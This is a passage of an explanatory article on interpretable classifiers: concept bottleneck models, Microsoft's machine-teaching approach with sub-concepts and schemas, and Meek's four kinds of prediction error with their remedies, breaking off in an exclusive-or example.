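# Predicting through named concepts: inspecting and debugging learned models with semantic features and sub-concepts

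## What it means to predict through named concepts

Most machine-learning models that sort images or texts into categories predict the category directly from the raw input. Some first estimate properties that people have words for, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur or whether a bird has a curved beak, and then predict the category from those estimates. The best-known are concept bottleneck models, named in 2020, though researchers had built systems that worked the same way more than ten years earlier. Such models let a radiologist notice that the model has scored a bone spur where the X-ray shows only a smudge, correct that score and get a new prediction. It is much less clear how often the estimates measure the properties they are named after.

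### The direct route

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers train it on examples labeled with the right answers, such as X-rays graded by radiologists, instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose initial values are more or less arbitrary. A training procedure runs each example through the formula, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the developers test the classifier on examples they kept out of training.

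In a neural network, the formula is a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the numbers in the layer below. The numbers computed between the input and the answer are the network's internal values. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual image classifier as two parts: a feature extractor that turns the picture into a list of internal values, and a classifier head that turns the list into a category. Training only requires that the list lead to right answers on the training examples. No single value has to match a property a person would recognise, so a developer who prints the list sees unnamed numbers.

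This makes mistakes hard to trace. If the network grades a healthy knee as severely arthritic, the developer knows that the grade is wrong but little else. Correct answers can be even more troublesome, because the network may be relying on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Medical imaging has a long record of these. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting such shortcuts, mentions two examples. In one, chest drains were used to predict a collapsed lung, but a drain is the treatment, so it tends to appear after diagnosis. In the other, the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels.

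Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research archive, to predict which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so random guessing gives 0.5. Both scores are low for a diagnosis, but a knee X-ray ought to give no better than 0.5. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, models of this kind use cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and site markers, and attempts to remove these cues had little success. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that after the team blocked one cue, the model would "instead learn another it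 previously ignored".

A map of the pixels that mattered most to a prediction can show that the network relies on something in the corner of the film. It helps less when the network uses the wrong feature of the right region, because the map shows only a location, and a doctor wants to know which property the network found there. *Mask of Truth*, a study that blanked out parts of medical images to see what networks depended on, raises this concern about glaucoma detection from photographs of the eye.

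### The same decision through concepts

A *concept* is a property, such as "bone spur", that a person can name and judge present or absent in an example. A *semantic feature* is a model input or intermediate value that stands for a concept a person understands. The feature can misrepresent the concept, for example by indicating a bone spur in a knee that has none. The *concept score* is the number the model gives for how strongly the concept is present, often on a scale from 0 to 1. A concept bottleneck model computes these scores from the input and passes only the scores to a second stage, the *label predictor*, which uses them to produce the final answer.

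Here is an invented example, far smaller than any real system. A model grades knees using two concepts, and its label predictor is a weighted sum:

severity score = 2.0 × narrow joint space + 1.0 × bone spur − 1.5

Any total above zero counts as severe. For one X-ray, the concept scores are 0.9 for narrow joint space and 0.2 for bone spur, so the total is 1.8 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is severe. A radiologist checks the X-ray, finds the joint space normal and sets that score to 0. The total falls to 0 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3, which is not severe. Replacing a predicted concept score with a corrected value and recomputing the answer is an *intervention*. If the radiologist had set only the bone spur score to 0, the total would have been 0.3, still severe, so the severe result depended on the joint space score.

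The sum also separates errors in the concept scores from faults in the weights or the list of concepts, which a direct network mixes together. For example, another knee might have a large bone spur and a normal joint space, which the model correctly scores as 1 and 0. The total is −0.5. If radiologists would call that knee severe, the developer has to change the weights or add a missing concept, because the scores are already right.

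The sum doesn't show how the model arrived at the 0.9, though. The first stage is still a neural network that turns pixels into numbers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), who named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, computed their knee concepts with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The beer experiment used the same type of network and the same archive. If such a network can detect enough about equipment and sites to guess at drinking habits, it can presumably use the same information to predict "bone spur" when one clinic records more bone spurs than another.

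### Where the names come from

Developers get named concepts in three ways, and the main difference between them is when the name arrives.

People can supply the concepts before training. Koh and colleagues took ten variables that radiologists already assess when they grade a knee, and trained one score to match each. The stage that predicts the concepts and the stage that predicts the answer from them can be trained together or separately, and the choice affects the results. Supplying the concepts first fixes the meaning of each score, but somebody has to label the training examples for every concept as well as for the answer. Many recent projects automate that work by having a language model propose the concepts and an image-and-text model score them, but each concept is still named before it is scored.

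Developers can also look for concepts inside a finished network using a *probe*, a simple model trained on another model's internal values to test what information they hold. Probes sometimes recover little information about the concepts. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to a standard bird classifier, the probes got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, against about 3% for models trained on those attributes from the start. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. A probe is also not part of the network's computation, so editing its output doesn't change the network's answer. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) presents a method for applying concept corrections to an already trained network, and reports that the corrections work considerably better after extra training for that purpose.

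The remaining way is to have an algorithm search the data or the network's internal values for recurring patterns, and to name them afterwards. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite the internal values as combinations of a few active features. A person or a language model then inspects the examples where a pattern is strong and proposes a label. The search may find patterns no expert would have thought to list, but it may also return thousands of features, more than anyone will read, and each label is a guess at what the pattern represents.

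*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, separates choosing and defining concepts from connecting them to patterns in the data. A concept's score has *grounding* if it is driven by the evidence a person would use to judge the concept. When people choose the concepts first, the meaning is fixed but the scores may lack grounding. An algorithm that finds the patterns first makes the connection to the data secure, but the names given to those patterns may not fit them.

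### The 2009 attribute classifiers and the return of the idea

Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 small classifiers for describable traits such as "eyeglasses", "round jaw" and "smiling", ran them on both photographs, and trained a final classifier to compare the two lists of scores. Each trait needed at least 1,000 labelled faces. The team bought the labels from online workers, kept only those on which three people agreed, and collected over 125,000 in a month for less than $5,000. The trait classifiers' accuracy ranged from 64.5% for wavy hair to 95.5% for whether a photograph was in colour.

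The named traits alone gave 83.6% accuracy on a standard set of face pairs. Kumar and colleagues suspected that many cues to identity are hard to describe in words, so they also built classifiers for resemblance to particular people, such as having a mouth like a certain actor's. These did about as well as the named traits, and the two together reached 85.3%, the best result published up to then. People scored 99.2%. When the faces were blacked out, people still matched 94.3% of the pairs correctly from hair, clothes and background. This is a clear case of spurious correlation, and the team rightly hid the background from their own system.

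Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used named properties to recognise animals without any training pictures of them, which a direct classifier cannot do. They started from an older table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each of 50 animals, and assembled over 30,000 photographs to go with it. A system that has learned to recognise stripes and hooves from other species can identify a new one from its row in the table. Because the table describes species rather than individual photographs, a zebra is listed as having hooves even when long grass hides them in the picture.

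End-to-end networks, which learn the whole path from pixels to answer in one training process, soon became more accurate than these systems, partly because the early systems did not use such networks. Kumar's trait classifiers, for instance, used hand-designed measurements of edges and colours. Relying on a list of concepts is also a restriction, because anything missing from the list cannot contribute to the answer, a limit that direct networks don't have. Koh and colleagues recall that this history left people believing they had to choose between accuracy and named concepts. The approach survived mainly in problems with very few training examples, where properties shared between categories are most useful.

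Interest in predicting through named concepts revived when Koh and colleagues showed that the approach could sacrifice little accuracy. They took a modern network, resized one layer to have one value per concept, and added a training term that pulled each value towards its concept. The resulting models were about as accurate as direct ones on knee X-rays, and the best of them came close on birds. The models also allowed interventions, which the older work had not explored. Research grew slowly at first and then very quickly. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020, eleven from 2023 and fifty from 2025.

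In the field they describe, more than 80% of the papers work only with images, and nearly all sort inputs into categories. A typical recent system uses a large pretrained image-and-text model to score concepts that a language model proposed, then combines the scores in a weighted sum much like the one for the invented knee. Few studies involve real users, and those that do often test whether the concept names make sense to people rather than whether people can do anything useful with them.

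### Three questions to ask of any such model

One test of whether a model predicts through named concepts is whether its prediction depends on the concepts alone. Some models predict concepts alongside the answer instead of using them to reach it, and Koh and colleagues point out that editing a concept in such a model does not change the answer. Other models give the second stage extra input. Kumar's final classifier received six measurements besides the traits, including the angle of the head and a quality measure based on file size, and they improved its accuracy slightly. A model can fail the test even when it is designed to pass only the predicted concepts to the final stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a value which predicts a concept well may also carry other information. When that information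 concerns the answer, researchers call it leakage.

The usual evidence that concepts match their names is *concept accuracy*, or how often the predicted concepts match the labels. High concept accuracy is necessary, but it is weak evidence on its own, because a score that tracks the scanner instead of the named concept can still be accurate on a test set with the same quirks as the training set. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested the concepts more directly by tracing their scores back to the parts of the input that influenced them, and found that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

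An intervention changes a concept score in the model, but not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the predicted grade, so a gain in accuracy after corrections doesn't prove that the relationships the model has learned are medically correct. The gain is still useful, provided that someone at the clinic can spot the wrong score and has time to fix it.

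A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose the model in the invented example based its 0.9 for narrow joint space on the make of the scanner. Its answer still depends only on the two concept scores, but one of them has the wrong name. The radiologist's correction still fixes the answer for that patient, but the next healthy knee from the same scanner will get 0.9 again.

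## Teaching a text classifier through sub-concepts

Changing a model, rather than correcting a single prediction, is normally a job for a machine-learning specialist, who may not know the subject the model deals with. *Machine teaching* aims to let a subject expert do this job instead. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) at Microsoft Research described the approach in *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, mostly with web pages and other documents in mind. The expert, whom they call the teacher, builds a classifier out of smaller classifiers for simpler concepts and fixes it by working on those parts.

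Simard and colleagues were reacting to how product teams built classifiers at the time. The person who owned the problem would write labelling guidelines, send perhaps 50,000 documents to outside labellers, and sometimes discover from the results that the guidelines were wrong. Once the labels were usable, a machine-learning expert picked an algorithm and engineers adjusted the inputs. If the model failed on live traffic, the team started over. One round typically took weeks, and by the time a working model broke, the people who understood it might have moved to other jobs. At a Microsoft conference in 2016, an audience member said her worst nightmare was a good model that nobody could reproduce, which she had seen happen hundreds of times at Bing, the company's search engine.

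### What the teacher supplies

Simard and colleagues define a *concept* as a mapping from any example to a label value. For instance, the concept of a recipe page returns one for web pages that contain a cooking recipe and zero for all others. The definition includes mappings that have no name, though all the concepts in their examples have one. A *feature* is a concept that assigns each example a single number, and they mostly use the word when the concept serves as an input to a model. Whether the word "recipe" occurs on a page is both a concept and a useful feature for the recipe classifier. A *schema* is a graph of relationships between concepts, which might record that tennis is a sport and that tennis and soccer exclude each other. *Decomposition* means using simpler concepts to express more complex ones.

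A feature is just a concept in a particular role, so a trained classifier, which produces a number for every document, can be an input to a larger classifier. In an example on Microsoft's *Machine Teaching Group* page, models that recognise part numbers and prices can feed a model that extracts bills of materials, and may also help another model recognise sales receipts.

A teacher passes on knowledge by choosing examples as well as by labelling them. A teacher building a recipe classifier might search for "source of proteins" and find recipes for insects, which a random sample of pages would be unlikely to include. The teacher also picks features, usually by filling in a template written by an engineer. One template counts how many words from a list occur in a document, and a teacher working on car pages would fill the list with car brands. The remaining ways to pass on knowledge are to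 relate concepts in a schema and to decompose them.

Choosing features by hand is partly a defence against spurious correlations. Microsoft's feature article *Machine teaching* describes a system that has seen only a few cars labelled "good" or "bad" and might learn that good cars have a 2 as the fourth number on the licence plate. A teacher can prevent this by directing it to fuel consumption, crash tests and price. Similarly, Simard and colleagues note that counting the word "the" might happen to separate the training pages better than counting "recipe", but a teacher can see that it won't work on other pages. They say features chosen by a teacher are immune to over-training (fitting accidents of the training set) because they are chosen independently of that set. That seems too strong, since in their own procedure the teacher often adds a feature just after looking at a training page the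 model can't fit, and the feature may reflect an accident of that page. Experts can also choose features that they wrongly believe are predictive.

### The teaching loop

Simard and colleagues give a skeleton of the process, their Algorithm 1. In plain words, it runs like this:

1. If the model fits every labelled document, the teacher judges whether it is good enough, and stops if it is.
2. If it isn't, the teacher searches the unlabelled collection for a document that the model gets wrong and adds it to the training set with the right label. The system retrains the model, and the teacher goes back to step 1 as long as the model can fit all the labels.
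3. When the model can't fit them all, the teacher checks for wrong labels and corrects any that turn up.
4. If the labels are right, the model has no means of telling two kinds of document apart. The teacher adds or edits a feature, creates a new sub-concept, or changes the schema.

In an invented example, a teacher is building a gardening classifier whose only features count the words "plant", "soil" and "water". The teacher searches for pages about plants and finds one about a nuclear power plant, which the classifier misclassifies as gardening. The teacher labels it "not gardening" and adds it to the training set. The classifier still gets it wrong, because the page has the same three counts as a page about growing tomatoes, and no choice of weights can give different answers to identical inputs. The label is correct, so the teacher adds a feature that counts words such as "reactor" and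 "megawatt". The next error is a page of opening hours at a botanical garden. The teacher doubts that a word list will be enough and starts a separate "botanical garden" classifier, with its own examples and features. The teacher trains and corrects it in the same way, and uses its score as an input to the gardening classifier.

The model therefore starts small and gains features only when it fails, so Simard and colleagues see no need for the usual mathematical penalties that keep a model simple. With nested classifiers, however, retraining the botanical-garden classifier changes an input to every model that uses it, so a repair in one place can cause errors in another. They borrow a remedy from software engineering. Closely related classifiers retrain together, while a model outside the group keeps the old version of a sub-concept until its teacher chooses to update.

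Two of the algorithm's steps have no method behind them. Simard and colleagues say it is difficult to evaluate whether the model is good enough, put the question outside the scope of their paper, and suggest that the teacher could simply pause when the time or money runs out. Evaluation is difficult because a teacher who has searched for insect recipes and power plants ends up with a set of examples that doesn't resemble ordinary traffic. A teacher could follow the algorithm exactly and get a model that fits every label in that set, but still not know how accurate it is in use. Simard and colleagues also leave open how to find errors effectively. They suggest searching with the teacher's own concepts, for example for pages that mention proteins and get a low recipe score, but this can only find mistakes that the teacher thinks to look for.

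### Changing a definition without relabelling

The loop works towards a fixed target, but teachers often change their minds about the target as they read. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher first labels botanical gardens' web pages as gardening and later decides that they don't belong. If the teacher has only one pile of pages marked "gardening", they have to go through it and pick out the botanical gardens.

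A teacher who labelled by sub-concept from the start can avoid this. Suppose they have labelled 600 pages as home gardening, 150 as bonsai and 250 as botanical gardens, and the schema places all three under gardening. To exclude botanical gardens, the teacher removes one link from the schema, which turns those 250 pages from positive examples into negative ones. Restoring the link reverses the decision. The teacher's effort would be the same for 250,000 pages, although the computer still has to retrain the classifier. The schema also records the decision for whoever takes over the model.

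When the schema lists golf as a kind of sport, every page labelled "golf" is automatically a positive example for the sport classifier. If the teacher declares the two mutually exclusive, all those pages become negative examples and the tennis pages don't change. The teacher can only relabel pages this way for groups that were labelled separately. A teacher who wants to keep golf but exclude miniature golf, which has no label of its own, has to reread the golf pages.

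Simard and colleagues say that the extra labels in the gardening example benefit the teacher and do nothing for the learning algorithm. After the link is gone, the gardening labels are the same ones a patient teacher would have produced by hand, so the new classifier is no more accurate or easier to inspect than one trained on hand-made labels. It may even go straight from the words on a page to "gardening" without computing a botanical-garden score. The prediction passes through the sub-concepts only if the teacher also trains them as classifiers and uses their scores as features, which the paper suggests for bonsai and botanical gardens. A person reading the schema could easily confuse the two arrangements.

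### What a person can inspect

Simard and colleagues argue that a person can interpret a classifier by looking at its sub-concepts when those are its inputs. They concede that a sub-concept's inner workings may be opaque, and require only that its interface be readable. The interface of the botanical-garden classifier consists of its labels, its features and its place in the schema. Someone investigating a wrong answer might notice that a page about allotments got a high botanical-garden score, open the labelled pages behind that classifier and discover that a colleague had filed several allotment societies under botanical gardens. They could do this without knowing which algorithm trained the classifier. It would be hard to know where to start with a single large classifier and 50,000 labels.

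The interface records what the teacher meant by "botanical garden", but it doesn't show how the classifier gets from a page to a score. Suppose every botanical garden in the training set sells tickets online. The classifier may have learned to detect ticket sales, in which case a theme park will get a high score too. The labels and schema are correct, so inspecting them would reveal nothing wrong. To find the problem, somebody has to test the classifier on pages that sell tickets or describe a botanical garden but don't do both, such as pages for theme parks and for gardens with free entry.

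How much this matters depends on the features. If the teacher gives the classifier only lists of plant names and horticultural terms, it cannot directly detect ticket sales, and anyone who reads the lists can see that. If it also receives every word on the page, or the internal values of a large pretrained network, a reader can rule out very little from the list of features.

Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, object to black-box concepts because a concept may have picked up a spurious correlation, and its name would then mislead anyone who uses it to interpret the larger model. They instead define each concept as a plain list, an approach designed for data such as medical records. A patient has the concept "anxiety" if at least one code on the anxiety list appears in the patient's record. A clinician starts the list with a single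 code, such as generalised anxiety. The algorithm then proposes further codes, favouring those that would improve the final prediction and that the clinician is likely to accept, and the clinician approves or rejects each one. A code for insomnia might make the anxiety concept better at predicting psychiatric outcomes, but a clinician would reject it because insomnia isn't anxiety.

This makes a concept's score match its name about as closely as anything could, because the list is the entire concept. Lage and Doshi-Velez report that the method recovered the intended definitions with much less feedback than labelling individual records would take, and predicted about as well. However, the feedback was simulated, not given by clinicians. The method also needs raw inputs that already mean something, as diagnostic codes and many words do but pixels don't.

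### How people break down what they know

Machine teaching relies on experts being able to say what their concepts consist of. In *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching*, Ng, Suh and Ramos (2020) noted that little was known about how people do this, and watched people teach a learner to classify text documents. Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2019) had already described the set-up and some findings of what appears to be the same study in *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?* Twenty participants each had 45 minutes to teach an imaginary system, played by researchers, to label documents as "business", "food" or both. The participants marked up paper documents, wrote useful knowledge on sticky notes and arranged it all in a map. When the "system" didn't understand something, they broke it down further, for example by explaining a header in terms of font size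 or the order of the content.

The researchers told participants not to worry about how the learner worked, but participants formed theories about it anyway, and these shaped what they taught. Many wrote rules, such as labelling a document as food if certain keywords occurred more than five times. Some rated their clues with stars or called them strong or weak. Many also assumed that each piece of knowledge had to belong to only one label, even though they knew a document could have both labels. Some therefore dismissed "money" as too general because it could point to business or food, though a learner that adds up many weak clues might well have used it. In a later poster on the work, Ramos and colleagues conclude that teachers withheld useful knowledge because of how they thought the learner worked. This is a problem for machine teaching, which is meant to shield experts from the algorithm,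 because experts who know nothing about the algorithm will still guess how it works.

In *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020) studied the same skill with pictures. Twelve employees of a large technology company each taught an imaginary system called Pixie to recognise a person riding a bicycle, a person playing tennis, or a bird's nest in use. A researcher spoke for Pixie. In sessions of about an hour, participants described their concept without pictures, then explained their judgements on printed images, then corrected Pixie's mistakes.

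Participants generally described the typical case first and then the exceptions. Their descriptions contained objects and relations, as a schema does, but also much that a simple schema can't represent: hedges such as "often" and "mostly", conditions (a nest is in use if there are eggs in it), counts and negations. They could not describe some things, including twigs, water and the difference between natural and man-made, so they showed examples instead. They revised their descriptions when they saw counterexamples. One participant recalled reaching a point where continuing would have meant contradicting everything they had said before about who counts as playing tennis.

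Sultanum and colleagues then built a working Pixie and gave eight other people 40 minutes to teach it "person riding bicycle". Each wrote six descriptions on average, such as "person on top of bicycle", and drew boxes around the objects in photographs. Several found the task surprisingly hard. One had thought "bicycle" was a clear concept until they saw the pictures. Another had counted a scooter with a seat as a bicycle, but not the same scooter without one, and couldn't explain why. Half of them wanted to tell the system what a cyclist is not, or what to ignore, but the interface didn't let them. All eight labelled enough pictures to train the main concept, but only three had time to test any of the simpler ones.

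People in these sessions changed their definitions while they taught, which supports the case for making changes easy. But they tended to notice the distinctions they needed only after a counterexample turned up, when they had already labelled pictures without using those distinctions, so a schema would have spared them less relabelling than the gardening example suggests.

The descriptions people wrote played no part in the prototype's predictions, which came from standard object detectors trained only on the boxes. Sultanum and colleagues explain that the technology to predict a concept from such descriptions didn't yet exist, and they leave testing the effect on accuracy to later work. The participants had heard that the system would take everything they taught into account, and at least one blamed a poor result partly on their own muddled descriptions. Another asked whether deleting a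 wrong "handlebars" label would make the prediction of a cyclist go away. That is the right question to ask of a model that predicts through sub-concepts, but in this prototype the handlebars were not an input to the cyclist prediction. After 40 minutes with the model, participants could not tell from its behaviour whether their named concepts mattered.

Ziva, the tool in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021), collects concepts and justifications from experts and passes them to data scientists, who build the model. Twelve people in a laboratory and 88 online acted as experts on restaurant reviews. They felt more successful, but also more stressed, when they justified a judgement by picking out keywords than when they used other methods. Seven data scientists who saw the results thought the knowledge could help them produce initial labels and design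 features. The study concluded that such tools need to reduce the experts' workload.

### What became of the first products

The 2017 paper argues a position and reports no experiment comparing machine teaching with ordinary training. Simard and colleagues wanted machine teaching for small, specialised jobs with many documents and few labels, such as helping a paralegal sift through hundreds of thousands of briefs. They say powerful algorithms or hardware may be the better choice where labelled data is abundant, in fields such as speech, genomics and computer vision. Most of the later work on concept bottlenecks was in computer vision.

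They name two products as evidence of practical use. Bing Local was using extractors built with the team's tools to pull details out of web pages. LUIS (Language Understanding Intelligence Service) worked out what a customer wanted from a short message. According to Microsoft, UPS and the insurer Progressive were among the firms that built customer-service bots with it. A developer who wanted to recognise billing questions would supply four or five examples and the important keywords, and the service would train a classifier from them. This is machine teaching on a small scale, with examples and features but not necessarily a deep hierarchy of sub-concepts.

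LUIS stopped working on 31 March 2026, according to Microsoft's migration guide, which directs customers to a successor called conversational language understanding. Since 2025, the successor has been able to use a large language model to recognise the intent of a customer's message without extra training, according to Microsoft's release notes. Microsoft plans to close the successor too, on 31 March 2029, and advises developers to start new projects on its general-purpose models.

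None of this shows that sub-concepts failed, since companies retire products for many reasons. But it does weaken the argument that sub-concepts are needed because labels are scarce, since a language model can often sort messages without any labels. Someone still has to decide whether botanical gardens count as gardening, and a schema is still a convenient place to record that decision. A language model could score each sub-concept from its name and a one-sentence description, and the teacher could still move golf out of sport with one edit. But much of the transparency that Simard and colleagues described would be lost. If the model misclassified an allotment society as a botanical garden, the teacher would have no training pages to check for a labelling error and could only reword the description and try again.

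## Four kinds of prediction error and how to fix each

When a classifier mistakes an allotment society for a botanical garden, the cause may be a wrong label in the training set, a missing feature, or too few examples of allotments. Each needs a different repair, and a teacher who guesses wrong can spend days labeling pages when adding another word list would have fixed the error. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) sorts the possible causes into four kinds and proves that every prediction error involves at least one of them. The teaching loop in the machine-teaching paper by Simard and colleagues, which Meek co-wrote, depends on this kind of diagnosis.

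### The definitions

A teacher wants the machine to reproduce a *target function* c*, which gives the right label for every object. The teacher supplies a feature set F, which turns each object into a list of numbers, and a training set T of labelled objects. The learning algorithm L takes both and returns a classifier c = L(F, T). A prediction error is an object x for which c(x) ≠ c*(x).

The definitions also use the set of *learnable* classifiers, C(F, L), which contains every classifier that L could return from some training set using the features F. If the features are two word counts and L can only draw straight lines, C(F, L) contains every way of dividing a graph of the two counts with one straight line.

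A *mislabelling error* is a pair (x, y) in T with y ≠ c*(x), meaning that somebody gave the object x the wrong label. The classifier may then reproduce that label.

A *representation error* occurs when no classifier in C(F, L) labels every object in T correctly. The features may fail to distinguish objects that need different labels, which Meek calls feature blindness. Or the features may distinguish them, but the algorithm can only return classifiers too simple to use the difference.

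In a *learner error*, C(F, L) contains a classifier that is right about all of T, but L returns one that is not. Most algorithms choose a classifier by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the classifier fits the training set, often with a penalty added for large weights. If a correct classifier has a lower loss than the one returned, the search failed to minimise the loss, and this is an optimisation error. If every correct classifier has a higher loss, this is an objective error: the fault lies in the loss, and the search may have worked perfectly. Penalties are the most common cause of objective errors. Meek plots an example in which a linear classifier gets every training point right with no penalty and starts to make mistakes as the penalty grows.

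A *boundary error* is a wrong prediction on an object x outside the training set T that the teacher can fix by adding x to T with its correct label and retraining. The new classifier must be correct on the whole enlarged set. If it is, the features and the algorithm were adequate, and the old classifier only lacked an example near x. If it isn't, the teacher applies the definitions of representation and learner errors to the enlarged set.

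*ModelTracker* (Amershi, Chickering and colleagues, 2015) presented a visual tool that displays a model's performance example by example, so that a developer can go straight to a wrong prediction and inspect it. According to Meek, the paper used an earlier, shorter list of error sources: mislabelled data, feature deficiencies and insufficient data. The first two correspond to mislabelling and feature blindness. Meek counts insufficient data as an objective error, which is surprising because a shortage of examples sounds more like a boundary error. The reason may be that, under a penalty, adding one example sometimes doesn't move the boundary enough, while adding twenty would. The 2015 list leaves out boundary errors, failed searches and models that are too simple.

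### Why the four kinds cover every error

Slightly rearranged, Meek's proof goes like this. Let x be any object that the classifier gets wrong.

1. Check T for wrong labels. If there is one, there is a mislabelling error and the proof is finished.
2. If the labels are all right and x is in T, ask whether C(F, L) contains a classifier that is right about all of T. If it does, L failed to return it, because c is wrong about x, so there is a learner error. If it doesn't, there is a representation error.
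3. If the labels are all right and x is not in T, add x with its right label and retrain. If the new classifier is right about the whole enlarged set, x was a boundary error. If it isn't, it is wrong about some object in that set, and step 2 applies to the enlarged set.

The proof works for any data and any algorithm, because each step splits the remaining cases in two. But it may not identify what caused the error. Step 1 stops at any wrong label in T, even one that has nothing to do with x. For example, if a gardening classifier misclassifies a page about a nuclear power plant and its training set contains one mislabelled bonsai page, step 1 stops at the bonsai page. Several faults can also occur together, and the proof only shows that there is at least one.

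A program can't carry out the steps by itself either, because step 1 requires c*, and the teacher is using machine learning because nobody can write c* down. Meek gives an example with two training objects, x₁ labelled 1 and x₂ labelled 0, which the classifier can't tell apart. Perhaps every object should get a 1, and the label on x₂ is a mistake. Or perhaps both labels are right, and the teacher hasn't yet added a feature that equals 5 for x₁ and 7 for x₂. The training data is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows what the labels are supposed to mean can tell which is true.

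Sometimes the teacher doesn't know the right label. The definitions of these errors assume a fixed target concept, but people in the teaching studies kept revising theirs. Simard and colleagues let the teacher mark an ambiguous page as "don't care", to avoid using labels and features on a case that has no settled answer.

### Tests and remedies

Boundary errors are the easiest to test for. The software adds the misclassified example to the training set and retrains the model. If the model then classifies everything correctly, the error was a boundary error, and retraining has already fixed it. However, the example usually comes from a test set, and the developer can no longer use it to measure accuracy fairly once the model has trained on it.

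The result means much less for algorithms that memorise. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each object the label of the most similar training example. A page added to the training set becomes its own nearest neighbour, so every error on a new page will look like a boundary error unless another page has identical features. Suppose such a classifier recognises botanical gardens mainly by their ticket sales. Adding one misclassified theme park to the training set corrects that theme park but may leave most of the others wrong. The same can happen with a neural network large enough to memorise its training set.

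A teacher can rule out learner errors in advance by using a *consistent* algorithm, one that always returns a classifier with no training errors if a learnable one exists. Meek proves that one-nearest-neighbour and logistic regression without a penalty are both consistent. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each label, and its weights are trained to maximise the product of the probabilities of the correct labels. If a classifier gets even one example wrong, the correct label for that example has a probability of at most 1/2, so the product is also at most 1/2. If some weighted sum separates the two classes, multiplying all its weights by a large enough number brings the product arbitrarily close to 1, so weights that misclassify an example can't be the best.

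Developers often want a penalty anyway, because it can improve accuracy on new examples. They can still detect a learner error by reducing the penalty, retraining and checking whether the error disappears. The neural networks that score concepts in images have no such guarantee of consistency.

Once learner errors are eliminated, a training error must come from a wrong label or from the representation, and a person has to read examples to find out which. Meek suggests showing the person an *invalidation set*, a minimum-size training set that still produces an error. For a consistent linear classifier, it needs at most |F| + 2 examples, where |F| is the number of features. For one-nearest-neighbour, it is always two examples with identical features and different labels.

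With a single feature, the linear bound is three. Suppose the feature counts the word "plant", and the teacher has labelled a page with one mention as gardening, a page with five as not gardening, and a page with nine as gardening. No cut-off separates the middle page from the other two. The general bound follows from Kirchberger's 1903 theorem, which states that if no flat boundary can separate two classes of points in d dimensions, then the collection contains a group of at most d + 2 points that no flat boundary can separate by class.

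For a teacher with ten features and 50,000 labelled pages, this means that twelve pages are enough to show the fault. The teacher can read them and correct any wrong labels or, if the labels are right, think of a feature that would tell these pages apart. Meek, Simard and Zhu (2016) prove in *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* that if the labels in the set are right, the current features can never be sufficient, however many more pages the teacher labels. They also show that the bound can't be lowered in general, but suspect that real invalidation sets are usually far smaller. The guarantee doesn't help much if the classifier has a feature for each of 20,000 words.

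Meek doesn't explain how to find an invalidation set. One slow method is to remove examples one at a time, retrain, and put an example back only if its removal made the errors disappear. The remaining examples may not be the smallest set, but for a linear classifier their number cannot exceed the bound.

Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu, in *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, also try to give the developer a short list of examples to read. Their method starts from a wrong prediction and searches for a few training labels that, if changed, would correct it. They tried it on a model of flight delays trained on 500,000 examples, with lists of 10 to 100 labels. The method assumes the training data is at fault, so it will suggest label changes even when every label is right and the model lacks a feature.

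If the teacher adds a feature, it may be a poor one. Meek and colleagues show that an extra feature never makes a learnable target unlearnable for either of the algorithms they study, but it can increase the number of examples needed. With one-nearest-neighbour, a single bad feature can raise that number roughly in proportion to the number of objects. A linear classifier with sufficient features needs at most |F| + 1 well-chosen examples, where |F| is the number of features, so a bad feature raises that limit by only one.

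All these remedies require a known error. A consistent algorithm with many features can reproduce a wrong label exactly, so there is no training error and nobody has a reason to check the label. A missing feature can also go unnoticed until someone labels a page that needs it. *AnchorViz* (2018) presents a tool for finding such pages. Users choose examples as anchors, the tool arranges the other documents by their similarity to the anchors, and users look for related documents that the classifier treats differently. In a user study, people found more errors this way than by sampling at random or by looking at the documents the classifier was least certain about.

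### A label that no weighted sum can fit

Some representation errors persist even though the features distinguish every example. Simard and colleagues illustrate this with the *exclusive-or*, a label that is positive when exactly one of two features is present. Suppose a bilingual archive wants to find pages that need translating. Pages with only English or only French text do, but pages with text in both languages or only photographs don't. Let A be 1 if a page has English text, and let B be 1 if it has French text.

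A linear classifier computes w₁A + w₂B + k and answers yes if the total is above zero. To be right about all four kinds of page, it has to meet four conditions:

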